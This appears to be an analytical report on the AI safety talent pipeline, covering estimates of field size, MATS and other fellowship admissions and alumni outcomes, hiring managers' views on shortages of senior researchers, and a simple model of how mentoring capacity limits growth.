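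In February 2026, OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, whose task was to make sure that the company's work benefited humanity. According to Intelligibberish, the team had seven members and had existed for 16 months, and OpenAI moved its members to other jobs there. The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, writing of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most".

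These events reduce the workforce by less than they might seem to, because the field loses nobody when a member of a closed team joins another safety team or a researcher leaves a company for a non-profit. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people who left stopped working on safety.

McAleese's data record losses only when an entire organisation or its technical programme closes. Three technical groups in his table closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with 10 FTEs; the technical research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also with 10; and a group at New York University, with 5. MIRI itself remained open and is listed in the non-technical table as an advocacy organisation. Because he uses each organisation's 2025 size for all earlier years, OpenAI has 15 safety FTEs both before and after the 2024 departures.

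The field also has to replace people who leave, so it has to recruit more people than it grows by. If 10 per cent of a field of 600 leave in a year, it needs 210 newcomers that year to grow by 150.

### The estimates compared

The estimates below cover different groups of people, and several of those groups overlap, so adding them together would count many people twice.

| Estimate | Source | What it counts |
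|---|---|---|
| 85 FTEs, 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Full-time technical safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| About 373 people, 2026 | Olson, as reported by Mentat | Full-time safety staff at the same three companies and xAI, with "safety" undefined |
| About 400 FTEs, end of 2022 | Hilton | People working directly on existential risk from AI |
| More than 500 FTEs, 2025 | Arb Research | "Iterative alignment" alone, mostly company post-training teams |
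| About 1,100 FTEs, 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical and non-technical staff at listed AI safety organisations |
| 1,233 authors, 2020–2025 | Roytburg | People with two or more conference papers, all purely on safety |
| 9,634 authors, 2020–2025 | Roytburg | The same, but including people with only one paper |
| "A few thousand" people, 2026 | Qureshi | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI |

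## Admissions, places and outcomes in training programmes

Many more people want to work on AI safety than currently do. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to the MATS fellowship, twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. MATS made offers to 126 applicants.

### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of everyone who filled in the first form, and about 7 per cent of those who finished every stage of the application.

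The rate does not seem to have fallen since then. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd gave nearly the same figures for the latest cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a rate of 5.7 per cent for summer 2026.

Kidd also said that applications were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year, but interest in MATS may have hardly grown between summer 2025 and summer 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, a rise within Kidd's range, but MATS changed its application process between the two. In 2025 people apparently had to apply to particular mentors before their application counted as complete. In 2026 this step came later, after MATS had already rejected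 most applicants. If the 98 fellows of summer 2025 were 4.3 per cent of the people who filled in the first form, about 2,300 people filled it in, slightly more than in 2026.

Low acceptance rates also make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, which have 50 places each. Each fellowship accepts 5 per cent of its applicants, but half of the people get a place, as long as nobody takes two places.

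In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an unsuccessful applicant reports spending 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS told applicants for autumn 2026 to expect one to two hours. Even at two hours each, the 2,077 unsuccessful applicants for summer 2026 would have spent more than 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

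### Where MATS turns applicants away

The figures for summer 2026 come from a website with no named author or publisher. MATS or someone working for it almost certainly produced the site, because it covers five cohorts, uses internal data such as mentors' ratings of their fellows, and recommends changes for the autumn 2026 cohort. The overview is dated 10 May 2026, and a remark about saving a bug to "project memory" suggests that an AI tool did some of the work. The tables look more reliable than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. For example, the commentary describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, but in the table it falls from 44 to 35 per cent.

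| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

At the first stage, a language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. At the second, a language model graded the remaining applicants' materials. On the Empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS planned to pass about the top 600 applicants to the mentors. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three special routes for people whose scores were too low, which helped to raise the number to 804.

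The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than all the other stages combined, before any mentor had considered them for a stream. MATS made this cut because mentors could not review 2,000 applications. The cut probably excluded few people who would have won a place, since mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the 804 who got through. However, mentors may have seen the scores, in which case their choices are not an independent check on the scores.

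Mentors then turned down 615 of the 804. Of all the applicants who received no offer, only 63 (3 per cent) had a stream's approval, and MATS put them on a waiting list. With more places and the same rankings, MATS could have taken at most those 63, which would have made the cohort 50 per cent larger. Mentors might have approved more applicants if they had had more places, since someone who can supervise only two people has little reason to rank ten.

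Offer rates also varied by track. Of the people who chose the Empirical track, 6.4 per cent got an offer, compared with 3.8 per cent for Policy & Strategy and 2.2 per cent for Compute Infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some are counted in more than one group.

### How well MATS can pick people

Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that application data could explain 8 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in winter 2024–25, 34 per cent in summer 2025 and 26 per cent in winter 2026. Scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, had almost no correlation with the ratings in any of the three cohorts, although applicants with high scores were more likely to get in.

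MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors only rate people who got in. Someone who won a place despite a low score had probably impressed a mentor in another way, and may well perform as well as the high scorers. Applicants who failed the test and had no such strengths are missing from the data. The ratings are also crude, because a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, so the four marks mostly measure one overall impression.

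Even with these problems, it seems likely that luck plays a large part near the cut-off and that MATS rejects many people who would have done about as well as some of its fellows. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. This is weak evidence that MATS can take more people without lowering its standard, though people in the field disagree about whether its cohorts have got better or worse.

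### More would-be mentors than places

The MATS fellowship now turns away most would-be mentors. It accepted all of them in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026.

According to MATS's detailed account of its mentor selection for winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. It accepted 38 of the applicants. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors.

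MATS has plenty of volunteers, so something else must limit its growth. The mentors it rejects may not be good enough, or it may lack the money for more fellows or the offices, housing and staff to support them. Its selection process provides some evidence for each explanation.

Twelve advisers from research non-profits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, with a median of four advisers per applicant. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and some people between 5 and 7 who would add variety. It chose these cut-offs partly to get good mentors and partly to end up with about 80 fellows. It would presumably have set them lower if it had had room for 150 fellows, so some of the people it rejected were acceptable mentors.

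MATS accepted 11 of the 18 people who applied to be mentors in oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 who applied in interpretability. A year earlier, MATS had decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", so interpretability researchers faced harder competition regardless of their merits as mentors.

The way MATS filled its places suggests a small but real shortage of suitable mentors. Some accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS then offered more fellows to other mentors and added mentors from its waiting list, but filled only 77 of the 80 places. It had dozens of other volunteers and could have filled the last three places by lowering its standard for mentors, but chose not to.

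The number of mentors has since grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows in summer 2025, and about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows a year later. If a lack of approved mentors had been the only limit on MATS's growth, the number of fellows should have risen by much more than a fifth. But many of the new mentors may share a stream with colleagues and give it little time, so the hours of supervision may have risen less than the number of mentors.

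MATS could reduce its stipends if money were the limit. In a survey of its early alumni, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend. But a programme that stopped paying stipends would lose most of the others and would favour people with savings.

### Other programmes

SPAR, the part-time remote programme, accepted about 300 people for one round in 2025, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort. It can grow more cheaply because it pays no stipends and needs no housing.

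Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, takes about 25 people at a time and accepts about 3 per cent of applicants, which implies more than 800 applications per cohort. It had 129 alumni after seven cohorts. It has grown with demand, from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Fellows can request extensions of up to six months, and Pivotal accepted about 90 per cent of requests in its last cohort.

More than 200 people have taken part in the four-month Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025. Kidd thought that it accepted about 2 per cent of applicants, and attributed the low rate to the company's name. OpenAI's pilot of its own safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The Future Impact Group was fairly open to beginners in 2023, but its acceptance rate has since fallen below 2 per cent.

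Introductory courses are much easier to get into. One early alignment course made offers to 342 of its 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. Most people who want to learn about AI safety can do so, and their first serious obstacle is finding a mentor.

A field-builder who was collecting admissions data in spring 2026 found that many fellowship programmes take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few in policy and governance. These programmes get hundreds of applicants for each cohort, so either too few applicants meet their standards, or those who do want to work on subjects that no available mentor covers. More money for places would not help these programmes much.

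### How many fellows there are for each job

The same field-builder expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a fellowship in 2026, a large number for such a small field. MATS, one of the biggest fellowships, says it had trained just over 630 researchers in total by August 2026. It is now growing faster because in 2026 it ran three cohorts for the first time, up from two. Three cohorts of 120 would make 360 fellows a year.

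Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses 647 profiles of past and current fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal. Clay thinks the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, which would mean the nine programmes had about 1,300 to 1,900 alumni across all years. The estimate for 2026 alone is higher, so it probably includes many newer or part-time programmes.

McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent, applied to roughly 600 technical FTEs, gives about 130 extra posts a year. On these figures, 15 to 19 people finish a fellowship for every new technical post. The true ratio must be lower, because the number of people finishing fellowships is too high for this purpose and the number of new posts is too low.

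Some fellows appear in the total more than once, as Clay found that 11 per cent of alumni did another fellowship. Others study or work while they do a part-time programme, and are not yet looking for a job. If the estimate includes two SPAR rounds of 300 people, subtracting those participants and then 11 per cent of the rest leaves about 1,250 to 1,700 possible jobseekers.

Replacing people who leave, at 10 per cent a year, raises the number of openings from 130 to about 190 a year. Academic, company and policy jobs outside McAleese's technical count add more. If the field has 3,000 people, in line with 80,000 Hours's estimate of "a few thousand", the same rates of growth and departure give about 930 openings a year.

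The ratio is then between 1.3 and 9 fellows per opening. The range is wide because nobody knows the size of the field, but even at the lower end there are more fellows than jobs. Fellows also compete with experienced people who have never done a fellowship. However, a growth rate from past years could be too low for 2026. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI was doubling.

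Some fellows respond to the shortage of jobs by doing one fellowship after another. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls this "fellowship hopping" and notes that most of the people who do it are applying for jobs at the same time. In Clay's data, 20 per cent of alumni from ERA, another research fellowship, went on to a further fellowship, compared with 7 per cent from MATS. The MATS figure may be lower because about three quarters of its fellows get an extension, which serves the same purpose as a second fellowship.

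One of Clay's readers pointed out that some people need three months to change careers and others need six, so moving from one fellowship to another is not always a sign of failure. But a second fellowship takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer, and more of a mentor's time goes to someone who may already be ready for a job.

### The claim that 80 per cent of alumni stay in the field

MATS often states that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety, but it has applied this figure to different groups. In 2025 MATS gave it for people "who graduated before 2025". In January 2026 Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows to date, and said that they had gone on to "permanent jobs". The earlier group excludes the 77 fellows of winter 2024–25 and the 98 of summer 2025, which leaves about 270 people. The two versions therefore imply that about 215 and 355 alumni, respectively, work in AI safety.

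The narrower version is easier to believe, because in January 2026 many fellows from summer 2025 were still in their extensions and could not yet have had a permanent job. Kidd added that some of the 80 per cent were independent researchers living on grants. They are doing AI safety research, but they have no employer and their funding may run out within a year.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, and 72 people replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. The total of 78 per cent is close to the later figure of 80 per cent, but more than a third of the people it includes had no employer in the field.

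Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46 per cent) replied to the survey, and about 56 of those 72 (78 per cent) were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It was probably somewhat below 78 per cent, since people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

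A larger survey in 2025, with 123 respondents, doesn't settle the question. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part, and the results contain an apparent error. For one group of 18 people, the table lists 94 per cent at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier AI company. The two figures can't both be right unless the survey counted the companies as safety organisations or included past employers.

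Clay's rough estimate for the nine programmes together was also about 80 per cent. AI tools extracted the data from LinkedIn, and Clay judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. People who stay in the field have more reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, so the alumni missing from the data have probably left more often. If they stayed at half the rate of the alumni in the data, the share for all alumni would be 53 to 60 per cent.

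The 80 per cent figure for MATS alumni can't apply to everyone who now finishes a fellowship. If 80 per cent of 2,000 people stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 people a year, more than McAleese's count of everyone in it. MATS is unusually selective and well connected, and its older alumni looked for jobs when fewer alumni were competing for them.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company knows whom it has hired. More than 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If that rate applied to 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined, more than the 40 technical safety staff that McAleese attributed to the whole company in 2025. His figure was either too low or is now well out of date.

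Some alumni work on making AI more capable. Their share was 1.4 per cent in the 2024 survey, and Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of fellows worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. A commenter on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* put the figure for MATS at 10 per cent and thought this was too high. These people may cancel out some of the programme's benefit, depending on what they would have done without it.

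### What fellows would have done otherwise

A fellowship adds to the field only if, without it, its fellows would not have joined, would have joined later, or would have been worse at the work. MATS accepts about 6 per cent of its applicants, many of whom already have research experience. Clay found that 15 per cent of MATS alumni had already done another AI safety fellowship. Some of these people would surely have found a job in the field without MATS.

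In a MATS survey of early alumni, 78 per cent of those who had published research said that the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The survey combined these two answers, and "possibly" is a weak one. Another 10 per cent said that MATS had brought the publication forward by more than six months. According to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has said that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Because Apollo employs other people, one such case could matter more than dozens of fellows who would have found jobs anyway.

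Alumni are poor judges of what would have happened to them without the programme, and gratitude may lead those with good jobs to give it too much credit. They can say more reliably what they gained from it. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last three help fellows get jobs, but they may only change which of several good candidates an employer chooses, which would not add anyone to the field.

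Among early alumni in the 2024 survey, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of the other fellows. A larger cohort with less supervision might therefore be worth running. But the mentors who helped least were generally those with little time or experience, so there is a limit to how many fellows each mentor can take on.

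Clay left open what fellows would have done otherwise and asked readers for ideas. One good test would be to follow the 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 alongside the 126 who got an offer. At least one stream had ranked each person in both groups, and MATS's data suggest that small differences between applicants predict little about their later work. Some of the 63 will have got in when others dropped out, and they would have to count as fellows. If most of the rest are working on AI safety in two years, MATS adds far fewer people to the field than its alumni figures suggest.

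## Interviews with hiring managers about mentors and senior staff

More people finish fellowships than the field has jobs for, yet many employers say they struggle to hire. MATS interviewed people across the field about this in early 2024 and again in late 2025. John Teichman, who ran the second study, concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who want to join them.

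### Who MATS asked

The first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* by yams, Jones and colleagues, was published by MATS in May 2024 and consisted of 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. The report lists the interviewees as senior researchers, organisation leaders, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. Ryan Kidd, who managed the project, later described them more narrowly on the podcast Into AI Safety, as 31 "leaders or hiring managers" at all the major AI safety labs. The difference matters because a strategist who doesn't hire anyone can only give an impression of what employers want.

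Teichman conducted all 23 interviews for the second study in the last quarter of 2025, then analysed them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. They included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, had founded organisations or hired staff. Few worked in governance, so the findings are mainly about technical work.

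Both reports summarise what people said without counting the answers. Yams and colleagues present a "collective, distilled consensus", and Teichman calls the later report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". A statement in the later report that organisations want something could therefore refer to four organisations or twenty.

MATS also has a stake in the answers, because it trains people whom these employers hire, and a finding that employers depend on fellowships helps it raise money. But some findings are awkward for MATS. Interviewees said that three-month fellowships are often too short to judge a candidate, and they expected to need fewer juniors. The choice of organisations to interview is probably a bigger problem than any bias in the reporting. Employers that MATS knows well are more likely to hire its fellows and to share its idea of a good researcher.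 A university group that recruits from ordinary machine learning courses might have described different difficulties.

### From scarce supervision to selective hiring

Teichman's explanation starts with senior researchers' limited time. Each can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers, so an organisation with money for ten new researchers may have nobody to supervise them. If it hires them anyway, it risks overwhelming its senior staff.

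Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can choose their own projects and contribute right away. An applicant who does excellent work with four hours of help a week can be a worse hire than a slightly weaker one who needs none. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, it mainly considers whether an applicant is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others.

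This makes hiring mistakes more serious. It also makes applicants hard to assess, because the employer needs to know how someone works when left alone. A paper is weak evidence of that, since a supervisor may have supplied the idea and fixed the experiments. Interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a person, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless to them because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

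A fellowship gives employers the evidence they want because it serves as a long job trial. A mentor watches someone work for three months and can then compare them with previous fellows. Some interviewees said that three months often isn't enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so the rest of the increase would have to come from larger groups. Employers also asked for a standard written evaluation from each mentor, covering the fellow's independence, speed, communication and "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions.

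If organisations hire this way for long, the shortage could sustain itself. Junior researchers become senior by working under senior researchers, so employers that hire only researchers who are already fully trained don't add to the supply. Teichman's report therefore treats people who can eventually mentor others as a priority for training programmes.

Each step is plausible, but interviews can't establish that scarce supervision makes employers selective. An organisation with hundreds of applicants for one post would prefer an experienced person even if its senior staff had plenty of free time. A better test is whether organisations leave posts empty when they have the money to fill them. Kidd says hiring managers tell MATS that they do, because applicants don't meet their standard even though the need is clear. That is evidence against a simple shortage of money at those organisations,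 though higher salaries might attract people who meet the standard.

In a comment on the 2024 report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. That April, the team had written that its growth was likely to be "bottlenecked on management capacity". One of the report's authors replied to the comment that a single manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. The author also predicted that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would make the job less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. The number of juniors an organisation can take therefore depends partly on how it divides senior staff's work.

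Some companies give each manager more people. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI oversee 10 to 20 people, and he believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team oversaw 18. He offered these numbers as a sign of strain, but he also said that the Anthropic team was tripling every year, so heavy loads had not stopped it from growing. Neither he nor Teichman has measured how these loads affected the quality of the research.

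Kidd told Into AI Safety that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety. Yet MATS turns away most would-be mentors, including, he said in the same interview, at least 100 who were above its bar. Both can be true if they concern different kinds of supervision. A MATS mentor gives a fellow a few hours a week for a few months, while an employer needs someone who will take responsibility for a new colleague's work for years. The interviews are evidence that employers lack such supervisors, but not that fellowships lack mentors.

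### Employers with other limits

Teichman found that some large, established organisations could clearly have taken on more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. Teichman doesn't name these organisations or say how many there were. If they include frontier AI companies or government institutes, the exception could cover much of the field, because the ten largest technical organisations in McAleese's count employ nearly half of the staff. At such an organisation, having another good supervisor wouldn't lead to more hires until someone higher up approved more posts.

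Frontier companies also have safety jobs that fellowships rarely lead to. Their research staff test new ideas, while other engineers build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at other tasks. This work takes years of software experience, and MATS reports that companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for it. This part of the safety workforce can therefore grow through internal transfers, without safety researchers having to train newcomers.

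yams and colleagues found that in 2024, organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and their founders could usually handle the management themselves. More than half of the technical organisations on McAleese's list have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff, so a lack of supervision may not limit the typical organisation, even if it limits the organisations where most people work.

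The 2024 study began as a check on the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. It found that the claim was only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than deep insight into what to research. Teichman's later report describes the shortage of senior supervisors as a major limit for technical organisations generally. The problem may have spread as organisations grew, or Teichman may have talked to more employers who had it. Neither study gives counts, so there is no way to tell which.

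### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS used the 2024 interviews to divide researchers into three types. An *Iterator* runs experiments on an existing research agenda and uses each result to choose the next experiment. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. A *Connector* links theoretical arguments about AI risk to practical experiments and starts new agendas, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. An *Amplifier* knows enough to do research but is most useful for managing people and projects or communicating the results. MATS acknowledges that experienced researchers often don't fit neatly into one type.

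Most employers in 2024 wanted Iterators. Safety teams at frontier companies had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. One of the report's authors later recalled many of these teams asking for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, and this need seemed to become strong at around 20 staff. Some of these employers had noticed that people with a strong research vision were often bad at compromise, so they chose candidates who worked well with others and relied on existing leaders for the vision.

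Connectors were hard to place in jobs. A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's idea, so it has little use for a second person with a different idea. Academics rated Connectors more highly than companies or small organisations did, but they too wanted Iterators most.

The types also differ in how easily the field can recruit them from outside. Yams and colleagues thought organisations could often hire Amplifiers with little background in AI safety, while an Iterator might need six months or more of extra training. They considered it nearly impossible to hire a Connector from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long practice in conversation with others in the field. If they are right, a shortage of managers should be easier to fix than a shortage of people with new research ideas. But they also found that too few Amplifiers were arriving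 from other fields to meet demand.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Highest at most kinds of organisation | Still highest for technical research | Falls for junior staff as AI takes over routine experiments |
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record | Higher than in 2024 | Rises within two years, according to most of the technical organisations interviewed |
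| Amplifier | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance | Becomes the highest of the three, according to Kidd |

One reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem with the ranking, because Connectors often found organisations, and nobody can interview an organisation that doesn't exist yet. Another reader complained that the report confused the jobs on offer with the work that alignment needs. Kidd replied that MATS was describing existing jobs and funding, and made no claim about which ones ought to exist. The ranking can therefore help someone looking for a job, but it is weak evidence of which researchers would do most to reduce the risk. Teichman's report suggests that training people to set new agendas may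 be worth more than training others to work on existing ones.

By late 2025, companies still wanted Iterators, but Teichman said in a comment that they were now looking for a mixture of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". In January 2026, however, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody was hiring Connectors, because the good ones were already well known and often led their own organisations. He expected Amplifiers to be in most demand within a year or two. Like Teichman's interviewees, he assumes that AI will do more of the technical work, but they disagree about whether this will leave a shortage of ideas worth testing or of people who can manage larger teams that include AI systems.

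When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not explicitly assessed this, but had the impression that the three types were still sound and the predictions were "directionally correct". The first report had made few testable predictions, however, because its interviewees disagreed about future needs. The forecast about Connectors is specific enough to test in late 2027, if MATS asks the same organisations again and counts their answers.

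### What employers expect from AI tools

Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that AI had "completely changed" how they work within three years. They were moving towards AI agents that could build an entire software feature on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they could see when an AI had designed a program badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite the tangled result.

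Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They thought they would need more people with good research taste and strategic judgement who could direct AI systems and work well with others. The report concludes that automation may raise the standard newcomers must meet, even though it makes many of their tasks easier.

Using AI agents to run experiments could make the shortage of supervisors better or worse. A senior researcher who gives experiments to an agent needs fewer juniors, and so has less supervising to do. But people have usually developed the judgement employers want by doing junior work and having someone correct it. If those jobs disappear, the field will need another way to train senior researchers.

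The comparison between senior and junior staff also depends on the AI tools available in late 2025. Better models produce code that needs less correction, which may shrink experienced engineers' advantage. Kidd was more optimistic about young people than Teichman's interviewees were, because many young people use the newest tools constantly. He still saw "huge demand" for experience.

### Evidence from outside MATS

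BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports the finding that employers want people who can work independently. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers found it hardest to recruit people who could own and lead work without much help and who cared deeply about AI risk. Such an engineer can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug. Since few people have five years of experience in AI safety, employers also accepted a strong record on similar projects elsewhere.

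BlueDot advertises its own introductory course on the same page as a way for experienced people to learn about AI risk, so it too benefits from its findings. It also mentions another possible cause of the shortage, which is that these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies. If lower pay keeps experienced engineers away, money is part of the problem even at an organisation that can afford all its advertised posts.

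An 80,000 Hours survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), is less discouraging for newcomers. It reports that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, can be enough for jobs outside technical research. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Senior researchers are not on that list. The survey covered a wider range of jobs than the MATS interviews, so it doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that demand for people who need almost no supervision is strongest in research.

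AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations, excluding the frontier companies, were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. A post counted as early-career if its title included a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. The count could therefore miss posts that stated no minimum, even if the employer was happy to hire a graduate. Advertisements also leave out many senior posts, which organisations fill through personal contacts. The figures fit Teichman's account of selective hiring, but they would look much the same if employers were selective only because they had so many applicants.

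The widest review of the evidence is Zurek (2026), *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek, a field-builder, collected every post and document on hiring needs and training that a search found from roughly the previous three years. Zurek left out material that seemed unreliable, outdated or repetitive, and added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff and conversations with other people in the field. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months, but several more experienced readers commented on drafts.

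Zurek concludes that the field is good at producing young technical researchers but lacks senior ones who could mentor them. New training programmes would still help if they aimed at more experienced people or at other gaps in hiring. For policy work, Zurek found almost no recent public information about what employers need, and Teichman's study also included few governance interviews. The review also covers operations staff, grantmakers and leaders, but Zurek found only anecdotes on several questions about them.

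The conclusion about senior researchers rests mainly on Teichman's interviews, and BlueDot's findings confirm it, so it isn't a third independent result. Zurek warns that most of the review outside grantmaking relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. In many of the documents, it is also unclear whether "research" means only technical work or includes law and policy.

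## How supervision limits growth, worked through with numbers

A small model shows how much a shortage of senior researchers to train newcomers can slow a field's growth. Its numbers are invented, so the growth rates mean little by themselves, but comparing them shows which changes would help most.

### Growth from training alone

Suppose a field gets all its senior researchers by training them. Each year, a share *m* of the seniors act as mentors, and each mentor takes on *k* new trainees. A share *p* of the trainees become seniors after *T* years, and a share *d* of the existing seniors leave the field. If growth is steady, the number of seniors is multiplied every year by a factor *g*, where

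g = 1 − d + mkp / g^T

The seniors who stay make up 1 − d, and newly trained seniors make up the rest. The number of new seniors is divided by g^T because their mentors came from the smaller field of T years ago.

With m = 0.3, k = 2, p = 0.5, d = 0.05 and T = 3, g is about 1.15, so the field grows by 15 per cent a year. If it has 100 seniors now, it had about 66 three years ago. About 20 of those 66 were mentors. They took on 40 trainees, and 20 of those trainees now become seniors. Five of the 100 current seniors leave, so next year there are 115.

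| Change to the model | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| No senior ever leaves | 18% |
| Training takes one year, not three | 20% |
| Each mentor takes four trainees a year, not two | 25% |
| Each mentor takes eight | 39% |

Doubling the share of seniors who mentor, or the share of trainees who become seniors, has the same effect as doubling the number of trainees per mentor. None of these changes doubles the growth rate, because the faster a field grows, the smaller it was, relative to its current size, when today's new seniors began training. Taking on more trainees doesn't increase the number of seniors until the fourth year, when the first larger group has finished.

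The number of trainees and the length of training are harder to separate in practice. A mentor who takes two new people a year and supervises each for three years has six at a time. If one year of supervision were enough, the mentor could take six new people every year, and the field would grow by 54 per cent. But hardly anyone is ready to lead research after one year, so *p* would fall sharply. MATS had about 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, so two a year is a reasonable figure for a mentor who takes part in more than one cohort. That figure leaves out the longer supervision that employers provide later.

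The model also leaves out experienced people who join from other fields. If they added 10 per cent to the number of seniors each year, growth would rise from 15 to 22 per cent, a bigger gain than from cutting training to one year. Companies can bring such people in quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. A three-year training programme could not have produced that rise in eight months, though the tally is only a proxy for where researchers put their effort.

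### Adding a limit on funded posts

Trained people also need funded posts. Suppose the field with 100 seniors has money for 130 senior posts, and funders add 10 per cent more posts each year. The table compares a field whose mentors keep taking two trainees a year with one whose mentors switch to four in year 0.

| Year | Funded posts | Seniors in post, two trainees per mentor | Seniors in post, four trainees per mentor |
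|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 173 | 151 | 151 |
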